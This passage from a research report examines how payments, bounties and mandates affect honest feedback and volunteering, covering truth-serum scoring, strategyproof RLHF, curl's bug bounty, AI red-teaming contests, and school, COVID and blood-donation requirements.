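| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Ordinary pay and a bonus for exaggerating | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum and a bonus for exaggerating | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum almost eliminated the effect of the bonus, and people still recognized nearly as many real items as they did under ordinary pay. In the first experiment, they also took about a minute longer to answer the questions, which suggests they were more careful as well as more honest.

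Some of the improvement may have come from the explanation rather than the scores. In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the method rewarded honesty and that a professor at MIT had invented it and published it in *Science*. In a third experiment, they paid 27 people by the score but explained nothing. These people claimed to recognize 19 percent of the invented items, compared with 13 percent for people who were also given the explanation and 24 percent for people under ordinary pay. They made fewer false claims as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments alone.

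This is the best evidence that a payment can make people more honest when the organizer doesn't use an answer key. It isn't direct evidence about AI feedback, because claiming to know a film that doesn't exist is a different kind of dishonesty from misreporting a taste. The method also can't correct sincere mistakes, as when 43 percent of people under the truth serum said they recognized a nonexistent third *Sister Act* film. Its mathematical guarantee requires a large sample of people who all update their beliefs by the rules of probability and expect others to be honest. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, so they ran experiments.

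Lehmann reviewed more than 25 rules of this general kind and found the evidence that they improve honesty sparse and mostly weak, so he does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He thinks their complexity is a large part of the problem. Explaining a rule in full can even backfire. *Belief Elicitation* tested a different rule, which economists had considered the best available for paying people to state probabilities. When people were clearly told about the incentives, more than 40 percent of reports were wrong, and only 15 percent of participants consistently reported the truth. Later experiments found few errors on easy questions and suggested that the earlier result depended on the screen design.

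A more basic obstacle for public comparison sites is that paying for agreement, peer prediction and the truth serum all require several people to judge the same pair of answers. Visitors to compar:IA and Arena ask their own questions, so usually no one else has seen the pair they vote on. To use any of these rules, a site would have to ask visitors to judge answers to other people's questions, which is harder and probably less fun.

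### Annotators who want to steer the model

All the rules so far assume that annotators care about their pay and not about how the developer uses their answers. But some volunteers care almost entirely about that use, and if they want to change the model's behavior, a few cents for honesty won't stop them from lying. Researchers have therefore looked for ways of combining people's feedback that leave nothing to gain by lying, which they call strategyproof methods.

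Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how an annotator can gain by exaggerating. In a version of their example, Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth. The developer must choose between a style that is fairly brief and fairly warm and one that is very brief but cold. It picks the style with the higher total value:

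| | Balanced style | Brief, cold style |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's real value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben's real value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Real total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value Ana reports if she pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after Ana's lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, the balanced style wins and Ana gets 0.5. Ana doesn't care about warmth, but if she pretends to dislike it, the cold style wins and she gets 0.75, while Ben gets nothing.

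Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are open to this kind of manipulation. In the worst case, one dishonest annotator can make the result of one of these methods almost worthless to everyone else, however many annotators there are. The annotator does this by claiming to care intensely about a trait that only their favorite option has and that nobody actually cares about. Ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's votes, can also be manipulated. Earlier work found that it acts like the Borda count, a voting system in which people can gain by ranking a strong rival to their favorite lower than they honestly would.

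Ensuring that annotators can never gain by lying can lead to much worse results. According to a theorem in voting theory, if a rule chooses among three or more options and nobody can gain by lying, it must always follow the same voter. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to show that any fully strategyproof form of RLHF can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible result, where *k* is the number of annotators, or 1 percent with 100 annotators. These worst cases involve sharp disagreement, so the risk is lower for a developer whose annotators mostly agree.

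### Medians, votes and lotteries

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection, based on the median. They estimate how much each annotator values each trait and take the middle value. Suppose three people value warmth at 1, 2 and 6. The average is 3 and the median is 2. If the third person claims 60 instead, the average jumps to 21, but the median stays at 2. This person can move the median only by claiming less than 2, which would make the model colder. The method also allows for uncertainty by choosing the model that does best under the least favorable plausible estimates.

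Under this method, the most that an annotator can gain by lying roughly halves when the number of comparisons per annotator quadruples. With more annotators and more comparisons, the model also approaches the one that is best for the group. But the guarantee requires each person's preferences to be a weighted sum of known traits of the answers, and the comparisons to cover the full range of what the model might do. The developer must also be able to change each trait independently, which is doubtful because warmer answers also tend to be longer.

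*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes two simpler rules that are fully strategyproof if preferences are weighted sums of this kind. The first takes a separate vote on every question the model will face. People can say only which answer they prefer, so they can't exaggerate, and because each vote affects only that question, they have no reason to misreport their preference. In RLHF, by contrast, a vote on one question also changes how the model answers others. The second rule picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences. A lie would affect the result only if the liar were picked, and then the truth would have served them better.

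Both rules have drawbacks. Nobody can vote on every question a chatbot will receive, so a developer would still have to predict most of the votes. The lottery may pick a participant with poor taste, although Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single compromise model can give everyone the same expected benefit as the lottery.

### Charging for influence

Charging people for the harm their influence does to others can discourage manipulation. Economists developed this approach, called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, for auctions and public projects. In the example, Ben would get the balanced style if Ana weren't there. If she is honest, he still gets it, so she pays nothing. If she lies, he loses 0.5, so she pays 0.5 and is left with 0.25, instead of the 0.5 she would have had by being honest.

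*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts this to training language models. It considers a company that trains one shared model for several groups, such as departments of a firm or hospitals with different specialties. Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by understating how much it likes its least favorite answers. With the right charges, each group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do, and this remains approximately true if the company measures preferences with some error.

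This scheme suits paying customers better than volunteers, because even people who report honestly may owe money. Without Ben, Ana would have had the cold style, worth 0.75 to her. His honest report leaves her 0.25 worse off, so he has to pay 0.25. A site could give everyone a fixed sum beforehand and deduct the charges, but it would still be asking volunteers to pay for giving their opinions. It would also have to put a monetary value on a friendlier chatbot.

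### Influence for accurate annotators

Another way to encourage honesty is to give accurate annotators more influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a navigation app that asks drivers whether a road is congested. Every driver's report starts with the same weight. Road sensors later show the actual traffic, and the app adjusts each driver's weight according to their accuracy. Drivers who want long-term influence therefore do best by reporting honestly.

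Hao and Duan measure how far the app falls short of what it would have achieved by always following the most accurate driver. Under their rule, the total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If it were 10 after 100 rounds, it would be about 100 after 10,000, so the average per round would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. If the app uses the median instead, the average shortfall doesn't fall toward zero, because the most accurate driver never gets more weight than the others.

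The guarantee depends on learning the truth afterwards, even if imperfectly, so it applies to reports about traffic but not to judgments of taste. A chatbot company could use the majority's opinion in place of the sensors, but it would then be rewarding agreement again, this time with influence instead of money.

None of these researchers tested whether people lie less under their rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer only theory. Sun and colleagues trained language models, and Hao and Duan used existing datasets. Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's preferences about subjects such as kidney allocation and chatbot answers, but only to calculate how each rule would affect them.

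### What the models leave out

In Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator's well-being is the value of the pay minus the burden of the effort. An unpaid voter is therefore always worse off for making an effort, so the model implies that compar:IA has no careful voters. Annotators in the model can refuse a contract if they have something better to do, but not because they find it insulting. Cai and Li note that work in this field usually assumes annotators are professionals under contract.

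Real people are often more honest than these models assume. When Weaver and Prelec paid people 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, with nothing to discourage lying, the average participant claimed 43 of 72 items and gave up $2.89 by not claiming the rest. This makes a payment rule less necessary and raises the risk that it will undermine that honesty. The experiments can't show whether the truth serum drives away volunteers, because everyone had signed up for a paid study.

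A rule that drives some volunteers away could still be worthwhile, depending on who leaves. In the earlier contest, 55 percent of people prefer A, but it loses with 49.5 percent of the vote because one voter in ten always votes against it. Suppose there are 1,000 voters, and a new payment rule makes half of the 100 dishonest ones vote honestly but leads 270 of the 900 honest ones to quit. If 55 percent of the newly honest voters prefer A, and those who quit are a random selection of the honest voters, A wins with 51.2 percent, so the result is more accurate even though the site has lost more than a quarter of its voters.

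But if those 270 people are typical, about 149 of them should prefer A. If 170 do, A's share falls to 48.3 percent, lower than before the site tried to encourage honesty. The people who quit might well be untypical. Under the truth serum, honest people get negative scores when their opinion is less common than others predicted. Someone who votes sincerely and keeps losing points could reasonably feel accused of lying. Test questions carry a milder version of this risk, since monitoring can put people off.

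These rules therefore suit paid panels better than public sites. A company can ask a panel to judge the same pairs and make predictions, and panel members already expect their work to be checked. For volunteers, a developer could avoid visible scores and reduce the weight of votes that look random, as Cai and Li propose. This doesn't stop determined liars, but it gives sincere volunteers no new reason to leave, though they might if they found out about it.

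## Do bounties improve red-teaming or crowd out volunteers?

Bounties have turned up many real flaws, but they have also attracted worthless reports that took volunteers a lot of time to check. It is less clear whether bounties discourage people who would have searched for free, because nobody seems to have tracked the same people before and after a program began paying. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software. The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer tool whose maintainers stopped paying for reports in January 2026 and soon received more and better reports.

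### Paying for results

Red-teaming avoids the main problem with paying for opinions, which is that nobody can check them. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can send a reproducer, a short script that triggers the flaw. The recipient can run it and pay only if the flaw is real.

But checking takes the recipient's time, and the sender doesn't bear that cost. Suppose a report has a chance *p* of earning a bounty *B* and costs the sender *c* in time and effort. Someone who cares only about money will send it if

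$$pB > c$$

With a $500 bounty and a 1 percent chance of success, a report is worth $5 on average to the person submitting it. That is enough to justify a minute with a chatbot but not a day spent reading code. Because this calculation leaves out the recipient's work of reviewing the report, tools that make reports easier to write can lead to many more bad ones even if the bounty stays the same.

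Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that each report to curl occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for at least half an hour each, and sometimes as long as three hours, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. The team therefore spends at least 10 hours for each real flaw when 15 percent of reports are genuine, and at least 30 hours when 5 percent are.

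False reports can also look convincing. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 that included a demonstration and output from a debugging tool. The function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the output was fake. Proposed changes to curl's code cause less trouble because about 200 automatic checks run on them before a person needs to review them.

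### The curl bounty

Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, writes in *The pressure* that it runs on about 30 billion phones, cars, servers and other devices. In April 2019 the project began paying for reports of security flaws through the company HackerOne. Rewards eventually ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Donations from curl's sponsors funded the rewards at first, and later the Internet Bug Bounty, which also paid for reports about Python, funded them.

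The program worked well for about five years. By the start of 2024, curl had received 415 reports, of which 64 described real security flaws and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The other two-thirds were useless, but Stenberg wrote that they were usually easy to recognize and wasted little time.

That changed as people began asking chatbots to find flaws and forwarding whatever came back. In the first half of 2025, about a fifth of the reports were obvious "AI slop" (worthless AI-generated text), and only about 5 percent were genuine. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the other senders too. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send bad reports, but they could open a new account the next week. According to Stenberg's weekly email of December 20, 2025, curl received twelve reports through HackerOne in one week and confirmed none of them.

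The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. It had paid $101,020 for 87 confirmed flaws, according to Elektroniktidningen's *cURL removes bug bounties*, or about $1,160 each. Stenberg hoped to remove the incentive to submit "made up lies" and expected the best researchers to keep reporting without pay. The project also moved its reporting page from HackerOne to GitHub, then moved it back a month later, still without rewards. The number and quality of reports changed as follows:

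| Period | Bounty | Reports | Confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | Yes | 415 in total | 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double the earlier rate | Under 5% |
| February 2026, on GitHub | No | 8 | At least 1 of the 8 |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Curl was receiving twice as many reports as in 2025, and the share confirmed had tripled, so the project was learning of real flaws at least six times as fast without paying for any of them.

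This success was hard on the maintainers. By late May they were getting more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed, and Stenberg's wife had become worried about his working hours. In July the team refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg later wrote that the maintainers felt relieved within days, went back to features they liked and remembered why they enjoyed open-source work. Reports were still unpaid when the break ended, so the workload, rather than money, had spoiled their enjoyment.

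### Money, platform or better tools?

Stenberg believed money was a large part of the problem in 2025. In a February 2026 talk, he called the $10,000 reward a "pipe dream" and said it was why people labeled every report critical. Reports fell after the bounty ended, which seems to support him.

But the change of platform probably explains most of that fall. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of February 27, 2026, that as soon as curl returned to HackerOne, new reports came in that seemed to have been held until the inbox reopened. He wrote in his March 13 email that none of the senders had asked about a reward, so they apparently knew there was no money.

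A bounty alone also doesn't cause a flood of reports. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Rails and Node.js. Their reports stayed flat or fell slightly over the year in which curl's rose sharply. Stenberg could not explain why curl was different.

The difference did not last. Node.js received more than 30 reports in about a month around the end of 2025, so it began requiring a minimum reputation score from senders (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports the project, reports that submissions then rose to 4.6 times their earlier level in February and that 65 arrived in March. Projects that had never paid could be flooded too. At Stenberg's talk, an audience member described a 600 percent increase in reports at a project with no bounty.

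Better AI tools are the best explanation for the rise in quality, because it happened at many projects at around the same time. Maintainers of more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel. The kernel's list used to get two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week because of slop, and in 2026 the list got five to ten a day, most of them correct. Asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg replied that it had changed nothing and credited the change in tools.

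Ending curl's bounty may still have kept some of the worst reports away. Google had paid between $100 and $31,337 for reports of flaws in its open-source software, but it suspended that bounty in October 2026 because the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated reports were invalid, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Around the same time, Stenberg wrote that slop had practically disappeared from curl. Chatbots could find real flaws by then, so a paying program may have kept attracting people who didn't check the results.

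However, Google and curl may count invalid reports differently. About 43 percent of the reports curl received in 2026 described ordinary bugs, which its maintainers were willing to fix, but a program that pays only for security flaws could reject all of them. Most reports to curl still do not identify a security flaw.

### Who reports flaws without a bounty?

Reports to curl increased after it ended its bounty, but this is poor evidence that the bounty had driven volunteers away, because reports also increased at projects that had not just ended one. It would be hard to find out whether earlier volunteers returned, since most people who report a flaw to curl have never contacted the project before and many use pseudonyms.

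Some people who report bugs to curl without pay from the project are also not volunteers. Companies that sell AI tools for checking code have found many of curl's bugs. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee, using the company's new scanner, reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. After the project signed up for regular scans, it received an automatic email on November 5 with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. One of the rejected reports included a proposed change that would have created the flaw it described.

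Others do it for their reputation. Joshua Rogers, who used AI to find many bugs in open-source projects and checked the results himself, told Elektroniktidningen that the real reward for finding a flaw in curl was fame. He argued that anyone who could find a critical flaw would not care much about $10,000. This only partly fits Bénabou and Tirole's signaling model, because a reported flaw shows skill as well as public spirit. Payment doesn't make the skill look less impressive, so it should damage a researcher's reputation less than a blood donor's.

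Rogers also pointed out that a reward worth the price of lunch in Sweden can be a lot of money elsewhere. Ending a bounty could therefore drive away people who can't afford to report flaws just for fame, changing who reports them even if the total stays the same. Stenberg accepted that some skilled professionals would probably lose interest too.

### How other programs responded

Several organizations dealt with the flood of reports without ending their bounties. Decred, a cryptocurrency project, announced in *Program Delays* (2026) that reports had increased tenfold in a year and that responses would take seven to ten days. It kept paying because the valid reports were still worth more than the trouble the others caused. Apple limited how many reports each researcher could have open at once, according to Ticong's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*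 (2026).

A cap on submissions makes sense because it forces people to choose their best findings and barely affects anyone who sends only a few. A reputation requirement keeps out people with a bad record but also newcomers with no record. In February 2026 Node.js stopped accepting HackerOne reports from people without a score and told them to contact its security staff on a chat service instead.

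People have also suggested that curl charge a fee for each report and refund it if the flaw is real. With a $10 deposit and the $500 bounty, someone sending a careless report with a 1 percent chance of success would lose about $5 on average, instead of making $5. Someone with an even chance of being right would still expect to make $245. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds are a lot of work, and because a fee would put off some people with real findings. It would also be odd to ask volunteers to risk money in order to help for free.

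The Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting new reports in the spring of 2026. It had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012, about 80 percent of it for finding flaws and 20 percent for fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne said this balance no longer made sense when AI found flaws faster than people could repair them. Node.js then lost its only source of rewards, and in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* it asks researchers to keep reporting flaws without pay.

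A bounty is riskier for a small volunteer project than for a large AI company, even if both get the same reports, because the company can pay staff to read the bad ones, while volunteers give up time they would rather spend on something else. Some large companies are spending more on bounties. Google paid a record $17.1 million across its programs in 2025 and expected to exceed that in 2026, according to SecurityWeek.

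### Is it a flaw?

Reports about AI models are harder to judge than reports about ordinary software. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the developer may not be able to reproduce a tester's failure on the first try. Whether an answer is a failure may also depend on what the developer intended. A program that crashes is clearly broken, but people disagree about whether a chatbot that declines to discuss a medicine is being safe or useless.

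The organizers of a 2024 exercise at DEF CON, a hacking conference, tried to solve this by judging a model against its own documentation. They offered $10,000 in bounties for flaws in OLMo, an open language model, and asked for broad problems missing from its model card, which describes what the model can do and its limits. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a prizewinner's account, explains that the organizers were not interested in one-off failures.

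*To Err is AI* (2024) describes an event in which 495 hackers took part and a panel from OLMo's safety program paid out $7,400. The panel spent two days deciding which reports had enough evidence to justify changing the documentation. It had to change its criteria and procedures during the event as technical, legal and ethical problems came up. Contributors who work for a reward could easily find this unfair, since a report rejected early in the event might have been accepted later.

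### Public exercises and competitions

DEF CON had held a much larger exercise without bounties a year earlier. In August 2023, 2,244 people tested models from eight organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Over two and a half days, they had 17,469 conversations on 21 topics, or about eight per person. They competed for points, earning 20 for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group, KQED reported.

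These people had reasons to take part besides making AI safer. They could try to outwit famous chatbots in front of other hackers, and the director of the White House's science office spent an hour at the event. The organizers also flew in 220 students from 18 states, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. A developer that just put up a web page asking for unpaid help could not expect the same turnout.

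Companies have since held competitions with larger prizes. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a new safeguard in a test with eight levels, and reported that 339 people had spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed every level and shared $55,000. That spring, the company Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute held a month-long contest in which participants tried to make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) break their rules.

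| Exercise | Participants | Activity | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | No bounties |
| DEF CON 2024 | 495 | Two days of reports on one model | $7,400 paid |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts, over 60,000 of them successful | $171,800 in prizes |

Anthropic's prizes averaged about $15 per hour of participants' time, but 335 of the 339 participants got nothing. The 2024 DEF CON bounties averaged about $15 per person. Most participants therefore either greatly overestimated their chances or enjoyed the challenge, which makes them more like people who enter chess tournaments with a cash prize than people who label data for a living.

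Attendance at DEF CON fell from 2,244 at the first event to 495 at the second. The second event involved one little-known model instead of eight famous ones, and it asked for careful evidence of a general problem instead of a single bad answer. Those differences alone could explain the lower turnout, so the fall is not evidence that bounties drive people away.

Anthropic's 2025 challenge came closest to a before-and-after test. It opened without a prize, and Anthropic added one two days later. Anthropic could have compared how many people took part and how long they kept trying before and after the announcement, but it published only totals for the whole event. Even daily counts would have been hard to interpret, because interest in a new challenge usually fades within days, while news of a prize attracts newcomers. To measure crowding out, Anthropic would have had to tell only some of the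 early participants about the prize and compare how long each group stayed.

People who test chatbots for fun may also do less once paid teams and automated tools have found the easier flaws, just as Python's maintainers did less in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

### What bounties leave unrewarded

A bounty suits flaws that one person can demonstrate in one report. Suppose instead that a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice to people who write in dialect. One bad answer could be chance, so a tester would have to compare hundreds of answers, and might find nothing. Yet this flaw could do more harm than a spectacular failure that only an expert can trigger. Most programs don't pay for this broader kind of evidence, though DEF CON's 2024 exercise was partly an attempt to do so.

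Google opened a bounty program for its AI products in October 2025, and its Chrome bounty also has reward categories for problems in AI features, according to Google (2026). The AI program pays for security flaws, such as one that exposes another user's private data. It doesn't pay people for getting a chatbot to say something false or offensive. Google wants users to report those answers, unpaid, through the product's feedback button. This is a reasonable way to limit disputes, but it leaves much of what this report calls red-teaming to volunteers.

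Bounties also tend to reward finding flaws more than fixing them. Stenberg complained that many people who reported flaws to curl argued at length that their finding was critical but rarely wrote a fix or helped improve the project afterwards. For an AI model, the equivalent of a fix might be a set of good answers to train on, or a test that shows whether the problem has returned. A developer that wants this help has to pay for it separately or rely on people who care about the result.

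Contributors also lose out when they must keep their findings secret. A developer has good reason to keep a dangerous flaw private until it has fixed it, but long or permanent secrecy takes away the fame that Rogers considers the main reward. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to anyone who could fully defeat GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse, but it chose the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so a winner could not publish the method.

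No study seems to have measured how many people refuse to take part because of such terms. The terms probably deter professionals, who sign such agreements regularly, less than they deter academics, who need to publish, and people who distrust the company. Artists who had tested OpenAI's video generator Sora protested in 2024, partly because OpenAI controlled what testers could show the public. Curl, by contrast, publishes reports once it has dealt with them, including those it rejects. Since October 2026 it has asked people to report minor flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help to judge and fix them. An AI developer could also have harmless failures reported in public and keep only the dangerous ones secret.

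## What happens when contributions are required or collected by default?

Requiring contributions usually gets more people to contribute while the rule lasts, but it can make them less willing and lead them to give little beyond the minimum. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory games, schools, COVID-19 rules and organ donation. AI companies don't seem to publish how many users refuse to share their data or how carefully reluctant users answer, so conclusions about AI depend on how well findings from those other settings apply to it.

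Pressure to contribute comes in four degrees:

| Pressure | How to avoid contributing | Example in AI | Example elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Change a setting or register an objection | Training on chats unless the user opts out | Presumed consent to organ donation |
| Condition | Give up the service or benefit | A prompt that blocks the chat until the user picks an answer | Community service as a condition of graduating |
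| Demand from an employer or group | Refuse and risk displeasing a boss or teacher | Recording how staff work in order to train AI | Workplace blood drives |
| Legal duty | Break the law | None known | Compulsory vaccination |

### A minimum that lowers the average

In 2006 the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld reported an experiment on control. One player had 120 points and could give some to a second player, who received twice as many as the first gave. The second player decided beforehand whether to require a gift of at least 10 points. The first player gave an average of 23 points when there was no minimum and 17.5 when there was one.

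The minimum forced selfish players to give something, but generous players reduced their gifts by more than the selfish ones added. Falk and Kosfeld thought this was because people felt distrusted. A minimum of 5 points lowered the average gift more than a minimum of 10 did, and a minimum of 20 barely changed it, presumably because selfish players then had to give so much more. A weak rule can therefore be worse than a strict one or none, much as a tiny payment can be worse than a larger one or none.

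In later experiments, however, a minimum often did not reduce effort when both players had agreed on it, and the harm disappeared when the minimum applied to both of them.

A comparison site could impose a similar minimum by requiring five votes before it unlocks its best models. The site can count votes but can't measure how much thought went into them, so users who dislike the rule could cast all five while putting less thought into each.

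### Compulsory volunteering at school

Many schools require students to do community service, partly in the hope that they will keep volunteering as adults. Stukas, Snyder and Clary tested this hope in *The Effects of “Mandatory Volunteerism” on Intentions to Volunteer* (1999). They first followed college students who had to volunteer to graduate. Students who had volunteered more in the past generally intended to volunteer more in future, except those who felt strongly controlled by the requirement.

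A second study compared students who had to serve with students who had a choice. Among those who had said beforehand that they were unlikely to volunteer freely, the requirement reduced intentions to volunteer later. It had little effect on the others, perhaps because they were willing to serve anyway.

Stukas, Snyder and Clary measured only intentions, but if they are right, compulsion mainly discourages the reluctant people it is meant to recruit. This is nearly the reverse of Goette and Stutzer's model of blood donation, in which the most dedicated donors have the most motivation to lose.

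Economists have studied actual volunteering in three places that introduced a community service requirement. In *Involuntary volunteering*, Helms (2013) found that Maryland's requirement increased volunteering among eighth-graders but probably reduced it among twelfth-graders. Students seem to have done their service earlier instead of doing more of it. In *Does 'compulsory volunteering' affect subsequent behavior?*, Yang (2017) found that Ontario's requirement led to more volunteering during high school but less afterwards than would otherwise have been expected. Lee and Cnaan (2025) studied South Korea's requirement in *Mandatory Community Service and Civic Engagement*.

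| Place and start | Required service | During school | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1992 | 75 hours in total | More in eighth grade, probably less in twelfth | Not measured |
| Ontario, 1999 | 40 hours in total | More | Less |
| South Korea, 1996 | 20 hours a year | Rose from about 14% of young people to 87% | No overall change |

The evidence from Ontario is mixed. A survey of 1,768 first-year university students compared the last class without the service requirement with the first class that had it. Later involvement was similar in the two classes, although their records of past service differed. University students may not represent the rest of their generation, since many of them would have volunteered anyway. Yang also found that volunteering fell among people whom the policy did not directly affect. Charities may have needed them less once thousands of students were looking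 for placements, but this is a guess.

Lee and Cnaan used a 2019 survey of 36,310 people to compare Koreans born just before and just after the cutoff for the requirement. Those near the cutoff were in their early forties by then. Across the whole sample, the requirement made no clear difference to volunteering or donating. Among people who had not gone beyond high school, it raised the share who volunteered by 7.4 percentage points, an increase of about 80 percent. Among people with a college degree, it lowered the share by an estimated 4.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

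Lee and Cnaan think the requirement introduced less privileged students to volunteering, which others had already experienced. This is plausible, but the effect is suspiciously large. The oldest students covered by the rule were in their last year of school when it began, so they had to do only about 20 hours of service, more than two decades before the survey. As with the Gothenburg blood experiment, the effect appears only after the sample is split. The requirement also had no clear effect on the less educated group's trust in society, interest in the news or membership of civic groups.

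Korea later suspended the requirement, and volunteering by young people dropped sharply, according to *Changes in Volunteering Landscape in South Korea During COVID-19* (2026), which uses 4.7 million records from 2019 to 2022. The pandemic must explain part of the drop. Still, an organization that relies on compulsory contributors should expect to lose many of them when contributing becomes optional.

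### Tracing apps and vaccines

COVID-19 gave researchers a chance to ask people about the same request as a recommendation and as an order. In spring 2020, Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, asked 4,799 Germans how far they agreed to follow five measures if the government strongly recommended them, and if it made them compulsory and checked. The largest difference concerned a phone app for tracing infections:

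| View of using the app | If voluntary | If compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Fully agree | 36% | 18% |
| Top two of five levels of agreement | 51% | 29% |
| Do not agree at all | 22% | 41% |

People were also less likely to agree to vaccination and limits on social contact when these were compulsory. Compulsion made no clear difference for masks and travel limits, because the people who liked it offset those who disliked it. Schmelz suggests that people resisted the app and the vaccine more because enforcing them intrudes on privacy. The same concern applies to an AI company that collects private conversations.

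The survey predicted voluntary behavior well. Six weeks after the app's launch, Germans had downloaded it to about 37 percent of the phones that could run it, almost exactly the share of respondents who had fully agreed to use it. No one could check the answers about compulsion this way because the government kept the app voluntary. Each respondent also answered both questions, which may have encouraged some to exaggerate the difference in protest.

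People who distrusted the government also objected more to compulsion, as did people who trusted their fellow citizens, possibly because they thought compulsion was unnecessary. Older people from the former East Germany, who had grown up with compulsory vaccination and surveillance, objected less to most of the measures than older West Germans did. Some users might therefore resist the same rule from an AI company much more than others.

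Compulsion may also do more harm when it comes early. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, surveyed 2,018 Germans three times between spring 2020 and May 2021. Only 3.3 percent consistently opposed voluntary vaccination, while 16.5 percent consistently opposed compulsory vaccination. Three-quarters of those who consistently opposed compulsory vaccination were willing to be vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey. An early mandate could have turned their temporary doubts into lasting opposition.

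By May 2021 most people were willing, and a mandate would have changed few of the others' minds. About half of the undecided would have stayed undecided, and the rest would have split almost evenly between willing and opposed. This suggests asking for volunteers first and considering a requirement only for people who have not responded.

These surveys measured whether people agreed with getting vaccinated, not whether they would obey the law. Schmelz mentions other research in which the vast majority of Germans said they would comply with compulsory masks. Obedience may be enough for public health, because a vaccine works even if the patient resents it. But a developer collecting human feedback wants the person's judgment, which a resentful person may not bother to give.

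A requirement can also change how people see their relationship with whoever imposes it. In *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, Schmelz and Bowles argue that enforcing a rule signals a hierarchy, while asking people to volunteer can treat them as members of a community. Users who think of a chatbot company as a business probably never felt like members of its community. Users of a public site such as compar:IA may have more of this feeling to lose.

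### Blood from relatives and colleagues

Some blood systems ask a patient's relatives to replace the blood the patient used, sometimes under threat of a fee. Titmuss estimated that people meeting such obligations gave about half of the blood in the United States. His figures don't show how many of them would otherwise have given voluntarily, so they can't show whether the obligation crowded out voluntary donations.

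Requiring families to replace the blood a patient uses or owe a fee gives donors a reason to hide an illness, much as paying them does. The requirement probably attracts fewer sick people than cash does, because patients' relatives are not especially likely to be desperate for money. But relatives may have no reason to donate again once they have replaced the blood.

Workplace blood donation relies on social pressure instead. In Beijing, the authorities send organizations a request each year, and each organization's leaders appoint a coordinator to recruit colleagues. Employees decide whether to take part, often knowing they will get time off or a small gift. Liu (2026), in *Core influencing factors of group blood donation in Beijing*, ranked four influences on success at 100 organizations. The priority leaders gave to donation came first, ahead of incentives, donors' engagement and the coordinator's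 skill.

Leaders might achieve this by setting an example or by making it awkward to refuse, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between the two. In *Perceptions of Pressure to Volunteer in an Employee Volunteering Program*, Stukas, Young and Nagpal surveyed about 300 people at a large Australian company that let staff volunteer for one day a year. Their results suggest that employees who feel pressured may be less inclined to volunteer again. However, the survey covered only people who had volunteered, so it missed anyone who refused because of the pressure.

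### Presumed consent to organ donation

Presumed consent for organ donation is the best-studied parallel to collecting AI data by default. Under this system, also called opt-out, the law treats people as willing to donate their organs after death unless they have objected.

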